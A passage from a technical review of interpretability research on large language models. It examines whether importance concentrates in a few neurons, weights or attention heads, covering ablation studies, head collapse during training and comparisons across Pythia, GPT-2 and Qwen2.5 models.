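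The neurons found in LLaVA also fit the explanation based on massive activations. Lu and colleagues broke the model by removing four numbers from the vectors that its MLPs write to the residual stream, two in the second layer and two in the 31st. LLaVA's language model derives from LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations appear in two dimensions in the second layer and fade after the 30th. The two neurons in the second layer may therefore create the massive activations, and the two in the 31st may remove them, although Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

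Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, apply a similar combination to single weights. They multiply each weight $\theta_i$ by the gradient of the loss $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

This score estimates how much removing a weight would raise the loss, since setting the weight to zero changes it by $-\theta_i$. Removing about 1,500 of the highest-scoring weights from LLaMA3.2-3B brought its accuracy close to zero on most of the programming, maths and common-sense tests. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did much less damage.

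Removing the weights with the lowest scores also made the models collapse, even though these scores are negative, which means that removing the weights was predicted to lower the loss. The score seems to identify weights that the model is sensitive to, but not to reliably predict the effect of removing many at once. Most of the selected weights are in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early layers, so the two methods probably identify different weaknesses.

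| Study | How the researchers chose the units | Number removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Activation spikes | 1 weight in Llama-7B | Collapse |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Weight size | 2 weights in each of five models | No effect |
| Qin and colleagues | Response to noise in the input | 3 to 45 neurons | Collapse |
| Ji and colleagues | Activity on four kinds of prompt | 22 to 11,483 neurons | Collapse |
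| Lu and colleagues, LLaVA | Activity | 4 or 5 neurons | Collapse |
| Lu and colleagues, InstructBLIP | Activity times gradient | 1,000 to 14,400 neurons | Collapse |
| Datta and colleagues | Weight times gradient | About 1,500 weights in LLaMA3.2-3B | Collapse |

No method of finding critical neurons works best in every model. Activity was enough to find five in LLaVA. But in three models with about 70 billion weights each, Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by activity or by gradient, and removing even the top 1,000 did only modest damage. Gradients may miss units that maintain an attention sink, because softmax is nearly flat when one token has almost all the attention.

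A set that causes collapse also may not be the smallest one that does. Most of these studies remove units in a fixed order and stop when the model fails, so the set can include units that don't matter. Only the two small models in which Qin and colleagues tried every combination are free of this problem, and even there a smaller set might exist outside the four.

### Doing the work or making it possible

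A model may collapse because the few removed units carry out much of its computation, so that removing them removes most of the information the model has extracted from the text. Alternatively, the units may provide a fixed condition that the rest of the network depends on. Removing a fuse similarly stops every appliance on its circuit, even though the fuse does none of the appliances' work.

The size of the damage supports the second interpretation. A model with no information about the text could give every token in its vocabulary the same probability, and its perplexity would then equal the vocabulary size. Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but its perplexity without its four critical neurons is nearly 1.6 million. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and its perplexity rose to $6 \times 10^{21}$. Both models do much worse than uniform guessing because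 they give extremely low probabilities to the correct tokens. Losing information can't explain all of this damage. Most of it must come from the misleading state that the removal creates in the rest of the network, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

The clearest way to tell the interpretations apart is to replace the units with constants. A constant has the right size but carries no information about the text, so if it restores performance, the units were providing support. In the two LLaMA2 models, replacing the massive activations with constants fully restored performance. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) makes the test stricter by using averages from one collection of text as the constants on three others, with separate averages for the first token and for later ones.

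Keystone neurons gave the opposite result. Ji and colleagues replaced the outputs of these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either their average over a response or their value at the first generated token. Accuracy was still zero on all four tests. They conclude that the model needs the exact values at each token, which would mean that the neurons carry information.

Sun and colleagues changed at most four numbers, at the particular tokens where massive activations occur, whereas Ji and colleagues held 90 neurons constant at every token the model generated. A neuron that outputs 1,000 at full stops and 0 everywhere else might average 50. Holding it at that average would make its output wrong at every token, even though it carries no information beyond whether the token is a full stop. Some keystone neurons could be like this while others carry much more information, and holding all 90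 constant together can't distinguish them.

Repairing a damaged model provides weaker evidence. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to one row of a weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the deleted weight, so the model evidently doesn't need that particular weight if something else can replace it. But a trained patch can carry information about the text, so its success doesn't show that the original weight provided only a constant.

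A better experiment would hold each critical neuron at one constant for the first token, one for each kind of punctuation mark and one for everything else. It would estimate these constants on one set of texts and test them on another, measuring both perplexity and the quality of generated answers. Holding the neurons constant one group at a time, and doing the same with random neurons, would show which of them need values that depend on the text. If the constants restored performance, the neurons would score very high under zero ablation but low under this test, and they would no longer be evidence that importance is concentrated in a few units.

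## Does importance become more concentrated during training?

A network starts training with random weights and heads that have no function, so any concentration in the finished model must develop during training. A few studies have looked for this change in saved checkpoints. The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 study that tracked inequality between heads throughout training, but it measured how active the heads were, not how much the model depended on them.

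### Measuring head collapse

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (ICML 2026) uses the term "head collapse" for a state in which a small, fixed set of attention heads is highly active and the rest are nearly idle. The name comes from a known problem in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts.

The researchers score each head by its gate, averaged over all the tokens in a batch of text. In ordinary attention, the gate is one minus the sink's share of attention. The researchers measure imbalance as the coefficient of variation of these scores within each layer, averaged over the layers.

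If two of the ten heads in a layer score 0.9 and the other eight score 0.1, the layer's coefficient of variation is 1.2. It would be 0 if all the heads scored the same and 3 if only one were active.

The researchers trained models with three kinds of attention, which differ in how a head can reduce its own output:

| Kind of attention | Example | What acts as the gate | How imbalance changed |
|---|---|---|---|
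| Vanilla | Llama 3, Qwen3 | One minus the attention to the first token | Rose gradually, with large swings |
| Sink | GPT-OSS, from OpenAI | One minus the attention to an artificial sink | Rose gradually |
| Gated | Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba | A number between 0 and 1 that the head computes from the residual stream | Rose sharply, then levelled off |

The artificial sink is a learned number $s$ that joins the other scores in the softmax but has no value vector. If $z_j$ is the head's score for token $j$, the gate is

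$$g = \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j}}{\sum_j e^{z_j} + e^{s}}$$

so the head closes its gate when none of the tokens scores well compared with $s$.

The models had 0.6, 1 and 2 billion weights, with 10, 13 and 16 heads in each layer. The researchers trained them on educational web pages, using 20 tokens per weight.

### How the imbalance grew

In every combination of size and attention type, imbalance rose early in training and eventually levelled off at a high value. Some rise was almost inevitable because the imbalance starts near zero. An untrained head spreads its attention nearly evenly, so over a text of 2,000 tokens it gives the first token about 0.4% of its attention on average. Every head in a vanilla model therefore starts with a gate of about 0.996. The lasting imbalance is more informative, since the idle heads could have become active later in training.

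The measure can also rise even if the differences between heads stay the same. Suppose half of the heads in a layer have a gate of 0.9 and half have 0.7, which gives a coefficient of 0.125. If every head then moves another 0.6 of its attention to the sink, the gates become 0.3 and 0.1. The difference between the two groups is still 0.2, but the coefficient rises to 0.5 because the mean has fallen. Some of the rise during training could therefore reflect a general increase in attention to the sink.

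### Why gated attention becomes unbalanced first

The researchers propose that head collapse in vanilla attention develops in four stages:

1. The first token's value vector shrinks, which they call value drain.
2. Heads can now attend to this token without adding much to the residual stream, so it becomes an attention sink.
3. The share of attention that a head gives to the sink now works as a gate on its output.
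4. Some heads keep their gates open and come to dominate, while others stay mostly closed.

This would explain why the three kinds of attention become unbalanced at different speeds. Gated attention has a working gate from the first step of training, so collapse can begin immediately. Sink attention can skip the first stage because its artificial sink has no value vector to shrink. A vanilla model must go through all four stages, and the researchers attribute its large swings to having to learn value drain and the sink together.

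As evidence, they tracked during training the relative length of the first token's value vector, the average attention to the sink and the imbalance. They found that collapse became stronger once a gate was established. They present the sequence as a hypothesis and say the stages can overlap.

Part of the sequence follows from how they measure collapse. In a vanilla model, the scores can't differ much until some heads attend strongly to the first token, so the measured collapse could hardly have come before the sink. But the claim that value drain makes collapse possible is a prediction that could be tested by preventing the first token's value vector from shrinking during training and checking whether the heads still become unbalanced.

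The researchers also suggest that heads which become dominant early receive larger updates, and so stay dominant. This is plausible because a nearly closed gate also weakens the training signal that reaches the head through its output. But they trained the models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight, so a weaker signal doesn't necessarily mean a smaller update. They did not test this part of the explanation separately.

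### Training with a penalty on imbalance

To see whether a more even use of heads would help, the researchers trained each of the nine models again with a penalty on imbalance:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{N_L} N_h\, \mathrm{CV}_\ell^2$$

where $N_L$ is the number of layers, $N_h$ is the number of heads in a layer, $\mathrm{CV}_\ell$ is the coefficient of variation in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The penalty reduced imbalance, and the average score on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming rose in all nine models:

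| Attention | 0.6 billion weights | 1 billion weights | 2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 39.54 → 40.82 | 42.59 → 43.35 | 45.46 → 46.83 |
| Sink | 40.31 → 41.11 | 43.27 → 43.75 | 46.35 → 46.50 |
| Gated | 40.43 → 41.35 | 42.69 → 43.98 | 46.30 → 47.70 |

The average gain is 0.94 points. The loss on unseen text also fell in all nine cases, by between 0.1% and 0.7%. These effects are small, and the study reports only one result for each combination, with no measure of variation between training runs. Some individual tests are also noisy. For example, the programming score of the largest vanilla model rose from 6.71% to 7.93%, which is two more correct answers out of 164. But if the penalty made no difference, all nine averages would rise only about one time in 512.

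The penalty didn't make these models worse, although it should have if they needed a few permanently dominant heads to perform well. So at this scale, strong imbalance in the gates seems to be a by-product of ordinary training and not a requirement for good performance.

A model may still need specialised heads, because the penalty applies to each head's average activity over a whole batch, and heads can satisfy it by being active on different tokens. If ten heads were each fully active on a different tenth of the tokens, their averages would be identical, even though only one head was active on any given token. The results suggest that something like this happened to some degree. Without the penalty, the same few heads were active on every dataset, whereas with it, activity was more even and which heads were active depended on the dataset.

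Balancing the heads of a model that had already been trained was harder. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the same penalty, the dominant heads kept their high scores and nearly all the others rose to match them. They argue that the dominant heads had become essential to the model and so were hard to change. They then exempted the top heads in each layer and balanced only the rest. Qwen3-8B then averaged 76.01 on reasoning tests, compared with 74.31 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 55.38 on long texts, compared with 50.67. A model may therefore come to depend on a few heads during training even if it could have learned to perform as well without them.

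### What the gate leaves open

The Qwen3-8B result also shows why evenly open gates aren't evidence that importance is evenly distributed. A head's gate can open wider without the head contributing more. If the gate doubles and the head's value vectors become half as long, the head's output and the effect of ablating it stay the same. The study doesn't report ablating individual heads in the balanced and unbalanced models, so it is unclear whether the penalty changed how much the models depended on each head.

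The gate also only approximates a head's activity, because it assumes that the first token's value vector contributes nothing. The researchers tested this assumption by setting that vector to zero in released models. When they did so only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention, Qwen3-8B's average on nine tests barely changed, from 70.36 to 70.38. When they did so in every head, the average fell to 64.10, and the MMLU score fell from 75.42 to 50.27. The researchers call the drop negligible, but it is much larger than any of the gains from balancing. Qwen3-14B's average fell by only 1.01 points. So in at least some models, the first token's value vector contributes to performance in heads that don't use that token mainly as a sink, and the gate underestimates how active these heads are.

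The opposite error occurs when a head has other sinks. In DeepSeek-V4, for example, the first token still receives substantial attention despite the model's artificial sink, so a gate based only on the artificial sink would be too high. This may be common, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that attention to the first token identified less than half as many removable heads as the best other score.

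The set of idle heads can also change from one input to the next. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the loss on the code.

### Released models of different sizes

In an appendix, the head-collapse study extends its claims to released GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 120 billion weights. The researchers ran each model on 500 school maths problems and drew a heatmap of the gate scores of all its heads. They conclude that collapse is worse in larger models, which use a smaller share of their heads.

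This is weaker evidence than the training curves. The appendix doesn't report the imbalance measure for these models, so the comparison depends on how the heatmaps look. All the scores come from maths problems, and heads that are idle on those may be active on other text. The models also differ in more than size, including their training data and the number of heads in each layer.

The researchers also say that larger models benefit more from balancing. Their results support this for the Qwen3 models they fine-tuned, where the average score on reasoning tests rose by 1.70 points with 8 billion weights and by 0.51 with 4 billion. In the models they trained from scratch, the gain did not grow with size. Averaged over the three kinds of attention, it was 1.00 points at 0.6 billion weights, 0.84 at 1 billion and 0.97 at 2 billion.

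### Activity and influence can diverge

Even if gates become more unequal during training, the effects of ablating heads may not. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked one head of Pythia-410M across training checkpoints, measuring how much attention the head paid to the second mention of a word and the size of its output along one chosen direction. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, the head's attention to that mention fell from 0.72 to 0.34, while its output along the chosen direction became almost nine times as large. Attention alone can therefore give the wrong impression of how a head's role is changing, though these measurements, like gates, aren't ablation scores.

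In the same study, the head selected in Pythia-160M was nearly inactive at step 2,000 and strongly engaged by step 3,000. This rise alone doesn't show that importance became more concentrated. A head chosen because it is strong at the end of training will usually have been weaker earlier, even if the distribution of importance never changed and different heads were the most important at different times.

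### Heads that trade places

Heads sometimes replace one another during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks, including the one in which the model must choose the right name. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between components. They then added connections in order of importance until the circuit achieved at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

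In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Another head was the model's main successor head until late in training, but lost that role just as a head in the last layer improved at the same task. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm stayed the same by measuring how much the name task depended on each of its main steps. In one step, for example, some heads reduce the name movers' attention to the wrong name. To score this step, the researchers ablated the path from these heads to the name movers and divided the effect by the effect of ablating all the earlier heads that could influence the name movers. The steps generally scored above 50%, and the heads that directly affect the answer scored above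 70%. The scores stayed stable after the circuit had formed and did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

So a model can keep the same division of labour while replacing the heads that carry it out. The ranking of heads can therefore change completely while importance stays just as concentrated, and the heads that dominate early in training don't always stay dominant, at least for a particular task.

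Circuit size is a rough measure of concentration, because a smaller circuit means that fewer components are enough to produce most of the performance. Tigges and colleagues found no general trend in circuit size during training. It stayed stable in some cases and fluctuated considerably in others, with no clear pattern by model or task. This is some evidence against a steady increase in concentration, although circuit size means little before a model has learned the task.

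Larger models had circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for one task, 0.72 for two others and 0.6 for the fourth. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the 0.9 correlation is significant. Larger models also have more components in total, so a larger circuit may still be a smaller share of the model.

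Tigges and colleagues also noticed that the total amount of successor behaviour in the circuits eventually declined, while performance on the task that uses it did not. They suggest that fewer heads may have been producing this behaviour, each with a larger effect. That would mean importance had become more concentrated, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Passing the baton

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) disabled particular attention heads at many training checkpoints to see when those heads mattered. They studied how Pythia models handle words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the word, then checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how closely related the two meanings were.

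Pythia-14M, the smallest model, came close to its final performance after about 1.4% of its training. Two heads in its third layer attended increasingly to the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated", at about the time performance improved. Rivière and Trott set the weights that compute these heads' queries and keys to zero. A head changed this way can't direct its attention to particular words, but it still writes to the residual stream, so the effect may be smaller than that of a full ablation.

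Disabling the first of the two heads did more harm early in training, and disabling the second did more harm later. Disabling both reduced performance more consistently throughout training. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". Disabling the two heads also did more harm than disabling two others in the same layer, and the difference grew as training went on. This fits with importance becoming more concentrated. But the researchers picked the two heads for their attention to the informative word and compared them with only two others, so the other 20 heads in the model might have become more important too.

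The effects were about 30 times smaller in Pythia-410M, where Rivière and Trott disabled six promising heads. By the end of training, disabling these heads did no more harm in the last 12 layers than disabling six comparison heads. They suggest that heads in the larger model may overlap in function, since it has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24. If so, some heads could become less important on their own during training because the model has developed other ways to do the same thing.

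### When an ability appears suddenly

An ability may appear suddenly in these models because one head becomes important or because many do. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the checkpoints just before and after a Pythia model learned a task, such as completing a repeated sequence of numbers. They compared ten already released versions of each model size, which differ in their random starting weights. The ability appeared at different times in different versions, and earlier on average in larger models.

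The researchers looked for the heads responsible by running the earlier checkpoint and giving each head, one at a time, the attention pattern it would have at the later checkpoint. They measured how much each change raised the probability of the correct answer. Giving the 16 heads with the largest effects their later patterns was enough to produce most of the ability in the earlier checkpoint. This shows that learning where to attend was the main obstacle.

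The effect grew as more heads received the later patterns, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the contribution is spread across many heads. For a single ability, though, 16 heads can still be a small minority. They are about 4% of the heads in Pythia-410M, but two thirds of those in Pythia-14M.

The important heads also depended on the example. Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different examples of the same copying task in Pythia-410M and found an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for random sets.

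Many of the heads with the largest effects in early checkpoints were turning into attention sinks. Baherwani and colleagues excluded them because they wanted heads with interpretable patterns. That suits their purpose, but it removes some of the highest scores, so the remaining scores don't represent the full distribution. The large effects of the excluded heads suggest that becoming idle can help a model. An untrained head adds an average of all the earlier tokens to the residual stream, and the model may predict better once the head stops doing so. If that is right, some of the imbalance in gates during training comes from heads learning when to do nothing.

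In a simpler experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer model with eight heads to compute each output from three particular bits of the input. The loss fell in sudden steps, and in one of them two heads changed from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern for a single output. Ablation effects probably develop similarly, with a few heads at a time becoming important for a specific ability. Importance for the overall loss would then become more concentrated if new abilities go to heads that are already important, and less concentrated if they go to idle ones.

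### Has anyone tracked the tail?

No study appears to have tracked the tail exponent of ablation effects over training. The work on rare-token neurons tracked a ranking of neurons by influence across checkpoints but did not report exponents, and Conjecture tracked the sizes of weights, not the effects of removing them.

The closest results come from *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), which set each of the 16 heads in a four-layer model to zero before, during and after a transition in its training. Before the transition, zeroing any one head raised the loss by less than 0.02. During it, the increase was 1.41 for one first-layer head, 1.0 to 1.3 for the other three in that layer, and only 0.10 to 0.14 for heads in the second layer. Afterwards, the increase was 3.1 to 3.7 for each of the four first-layer heads.

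The effects became far larger, but the top four heads became more equal. The largest of their effects was about 1.4 times the smallest during the transition and at most 1.2 times afterwards. Importance can therefore become more concentrated in the first layer while becoming more evenly spread within it. First-layer heads may also score high partly because every later layer receives their output, and setting them to zero may add some spoofing damage. Sixteen heads are far too few to estimate a tail.

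Other studies have ablated every head at several checkpoints for different purposes. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) did this at four checkpoints in a model with 36 heads, to test whether related arithmetic tasks used the same heads. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) ablated every head at five checkpoints in each of five models, the largest with 384 heads. They measured how each ablation changed the model's ability to predict human reading times. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant correlation between these changes and the type of head. They didn't examine how unequal the effects were.

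Recording the loss in the same experiments would allow a first test, but 384 heads are too few to detect a moderate change. If the top fifth of the scores followed a power law, a fall in the tail exponent from 2.0 to 1.5 would be only about 1.8 standard errors. With the 4,096 neurons in one MLP layer of Pythia-410M, the same fall would be nearly 6 standard errors, so neurons would make a better test. Scores from the earliest checkpoints would also need cautious interpretation, because the effects they measure may be mostly measurement error.

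Ablating components one at a time might still give a misleading trend, because redundancy can change during training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating four heads individually in a small trained model lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, while ablating all four together lowered it by 69 points, almost twice the sum. If heads begin to back each other up like this late in training, the individual scores of the most important heads will fall, and the tail will look lighter even if the model depends on that group as much as before. Ablating groups of heads at each checkpoint, or estimating Shapley values, would help distinguish a real change in concentration from a change in redundancy.

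## Are larger models more concentrated?

The head-collapse study concluded that larger models use a smaller share of their heads, while Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tend to have larger circuits. Both could be true, because a larger model can use more components but a smaller share of its total. Larger models usually have more heads and neurons, and this alone changes many measures of concentration.

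### What the number of heads changes by itself

Suppose one model has 144 heads and another has 1,024, and the importance scores in both come from the same exponential distribution. The table shows typical results.

| Measure | 144 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads that hold 80% of the total | 63 | 449 |
| Share of the top ten heads | 25% | 5.4% |
| Share of the top 10% of heads | 32% | 33% |
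| Highest score, as a multiple of the mean | 5.3 | 7.3 |

Work is spread more widely in the larger model by the first two measures, but its top head stands out more by the last. Only the share of work done by a fixed percentage of heads stays about the same, and even that can mislead in small models. The top 1% of 144 heads is 1.44 heads, which a researcher has to round. If the distribution has a heavy tail, a small model will also usually lack the rare, very high scores, so its top heads' share comes out too low.

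How quickly the highest score grows depends on the tail. The median of the highest of $n$ scores is about

$$\mu \ln\frac{n}{\ln 2} \;\;\text{(exponential with mean } \mu\text{)} \qquad\qquad x_{\min}\left(\frac{n}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/\alpha} \;\;\text{(Pareto)}$$

If head scores follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5, the highest score is typically about 12 times the mean among 144 heads and 43 times the mean among 1,024. The ratio of the top score to the mean could therefore be almost four times as high in the larger model, even though the distribution is the same. The top head's share of the total still falls, from about 8% to 4%. Under the exponential distribution, it falls much faster, from 3.7% to 0.7%.

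### Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026), Venkatesh argued that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: choosing the right name, copying from a repeated sequence of random tokens (induction), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads and removed them in order until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many heads were removed, with the share of the model's heads in brackets for Pythia.

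| Task | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 5 (3.5%) | 2 (0.5%) | 3 (0.3%) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | No induction found | 22 (5.7%) | 28 (2.7%) | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that the model knows | 135 (94%) | 36 (9.4%) | 4 (0.4%) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts that the whole family knows | 135 (94%) | 50 (13%) | 93 (9.1%) | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that induction in Pythia becomes more distributed as the models grow. This is true of the number of heads, which rises from 22 in Pythia-1.4B to 28 in Pythia-6.9B. But the total number of heads in the model rises from 384 to 1,024. If the effects of removing heads added up and their distribution stayed the same, the 22 would have risen to about 59. As a share of all heads, the number falls with model size in every row.

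The numbers vary a lot with the choice of facts. Breaking Pythia-6.9B's recall took 4 removals on the 357 facts it knew and 93 on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew. This 23-fold difference is far larger than the difference between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B on the shared facts.

The count also depends on how the heads are ranked. For the name task, Venkatesh scored each head on only 20 sentences. For induction, Venkatesh scored each head by how much attention it paid to the token the model should copy, which is not the same as its importance. Ranking errors raise the number of removals, as they may have done for the neurons in InstructBLIP. This problem is probably worse in models with more heads, because more unimportant heads can be ranked too high.

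### When several heads share keys and values

The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention. In ordinary multi-head attention, which the Pythia models use, each head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of stored keys and values, called a KV head. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ KV heads, each KV head serves $r = h/n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ query heads, and query head $i$ computes

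$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

where $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ is the number of the KV head that it uses. Each query head still has its own attention pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two KV heads in each layer, so each KV head serves six query heads.

Venkatesh attributes the concentration in Qwen2.5 to this sharing, because removing a KV head disables every query head that depends on it. But this also means that a removal in Qwen2.5 isn't comparable to one in Pythia. In each Qwen model, the five highest-scoring heads for the name task are neighbours in one layer and share a KV head, as would be expected if the experiment removed the shared values and so gave the whole group the same score.

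If the removals for induction worked in the same way, the 2, 6 and 6 removals disabled up to 14, 36 and 42 query heads, or fewer if some hit the same KV head. Pythia needed 22 and 28. Much of Qwen2.5's apparent advantage could therefore come from removing larger units. Removing one of the two KV heads in a layer removes half of that layer's attention output, compared with a sixteenth for one of the 16 heads in a Pythia-1.4B layer.

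### Damage from the first layer

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the critical KV head for both names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer receives this layer's output, so removing half or a quarter of its attention could harm almost anything the model does. For comparison, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that removing just any head isn't enough to cause damage, but not that the critical head has anything to do with names or facts. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after removing the same KV head would help settle this.

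The size of the damage also raises doubts. Removing the top head of Qwen2.5-1.5B moved the right name's logit from 1.37 above the wrong name's to 1.03 below it. If the model had only lost the information that distinguishes the names, the two logits should have been close. Perhaps other components favour the name that appears twice in the sentence, and the removed head normally outweighs them. Zero ablation may also have added spoofing damage, so mean ablation might give a different count.

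Induction is a partial exception. In the two larger Qwen models, the heads that attend to the token to be copied are mostly in the middle of the network, which would be expected if the model uses particular heads for this task. The induction results are therefore better evidence of a small specialised circuit than the single removals for names and facts.

Venkatesh also describes a "phase transition" between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which the recall of facts comes to depend on a single head. The evidence for it is inconsistent. The text gives the number of removals for Qwen2.5-0.5B as eight in one place and one in another, and the results table gives one. If one is correct, the count is the same for both sizes. Other figures suggest that one is too low. Removing all 28 query heads in layers 0 and 4 lowered accuracy from about 54% to 12.7%, if both figures use the same scale. That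 is a drop of about 77%, which is less than the 80% that one removal supposedly caused.

The two families also differ in training data, tokenisers and training methods, and Venkatesh used a question-and-answer format for facts in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without grouped-query attention, could isolate its effect. The comparison is some evidence that attention design can affect these counts more than size does, but it shows little about how importance is distributed, because the number of removals needed to reach 80% could be the same whether a few heads are equally important or importance follows a steep power law.

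### Removing five induction heads

Models of different sizes can also be compared using a fixed number of heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) identified the five heads in each model that attend most strongly to the token that an induction head would copy. Wang then gave the model a block of 128 random tokens, repeated once, and measured the induction gain, which is how much lower the average loss is on the second copy than on the first. Wang removed heads by mean ablation.

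Wang also removed a larger group of heads around the induction heads. Wang first used the weights to calculate how well the directions each head writes to match the directions later heads read from, then linked the pairs that matched unusually well and divided the linked heads into groups. The group in the table has the most induction heads.

| Model | Heads in the model | Gain lost without the five heads | Heads in the group | Gain lost without the group |
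|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% |

(A loss above 100% means that the model did worse on the second block than on the first.)

In the GPT-2 family, importance looks far less concentrated in the larger models. Removing the five heads raised the loss on the second block from 0.21 to 7.65 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.20 to 0.62 in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 Medium has more heads, but that alone can't easily explain the difference. If the scores in both models came from the same exponential distribution, the top five heads' share of the total would fall from about 15% to 7%, whereas the measured damage fell 13-fold.

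Redundancy is a better explanation. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the other 42 heads in the group and keeping the five induction heads destroyed 75.4% of the gain, so those 42 are clearly involved. The choice of the five may also be part of the explanation. The heads that attend most strongly to the right token aren't necessarily the most important, so removing a different five might have done more damage.

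Relative to the number of heads, induction seems more concentrated in the larger Pythia model, whereas it seems less concentrated in the larger GPT-2 models. Pythia-2.8B has seven times as many heads as Pythia-160M, but removing five heads still destroyed 41.3% of the gain. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that Pythia-12B compensated less fully for missing name heads than Pythia-410M did. There may be no general rule about how redundancy changes with model size.

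The groups don't show a trend with model size either. They contain 21%, 12% and 26% of the heads in the three GPT-2 models, and 43% in Pythia-2.8B. Wang formed them from connections between heads and didn't look for the smallest set that would stop induction. Part of the damage in GPT-2 Large was also not specific to the group, since removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside it destroyed 23.9% of the gain.

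Wang's results also show how much a baseline can matter. Venkatesh found no induction in Pythia-160M because the model's loss on the token to copy was 7.7 higher than random guessing would give. In Wang's test, the same model's loss fell from 24.6 on the first block to 7.3 on the second, compared with about 10.8 for uniform guessing. Pythia-160M apparently gives random tokens such low probabilities that it can benefit greatly from a repetition and still do worse than guessing, at least when the repeated part is short.

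### More induction heads, each less selective

*Spectral Probe-Circuits*, also from May 2026, counted the heads that pass a fixed test rather than removing a fixed number of heads. It defines a head's selectivity as its attention to a target token divided by the attention the token would get if the head attended equally to all positions. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity for the token to be copied is at least 50.

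By this test, a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights had 6 induction heads, and Pythia-410M had 11. Pythia-410M's heads were less selective, with a maximum of 203 compared with 681 in the smaller model. Removing three of its 11 heads cut Pythia-410M's accuracy on an induction test from 3.7% to 0.85%, and removing all 11 cut it to zero. The study concludes that induction in the larger model is spread over more heads but is not weaker overall.

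As a share of all heads, however, the count falls from 4.2% to 2.9%. A third model, Pythia-1B, has more than twice as many weights as Pythia-410M but only 128 heads, compared with 384. By the same test, it had just 3 induction heads, or 2.3% of the total. It therefore had fewer induction heads than Pythia-410M despite having more weights, which suggests that the count depends more on the number of heads than on the size of the model. The count also depends on the threshold. At a selectivity threshold of 30, Pythia-1B had 6 induction heads, and its accuracy reached zero only after all 11 heads with a selectivity of at least 10 were removed.

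The accuracy figures deserve some caution because they start so low. Pythia-410M's 3.7% means about 74 correct answers out of 2,000. In Pythia-1B, removing one random set of 11 heads from the same layers raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, which the study couldn't explain. Removing eight other random sets gave an average of 8%. Because removing random heads can raise accuracy this much, the test doesn't precisely measure how many heads a model needs.

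### Is the share of specialised heads constant?

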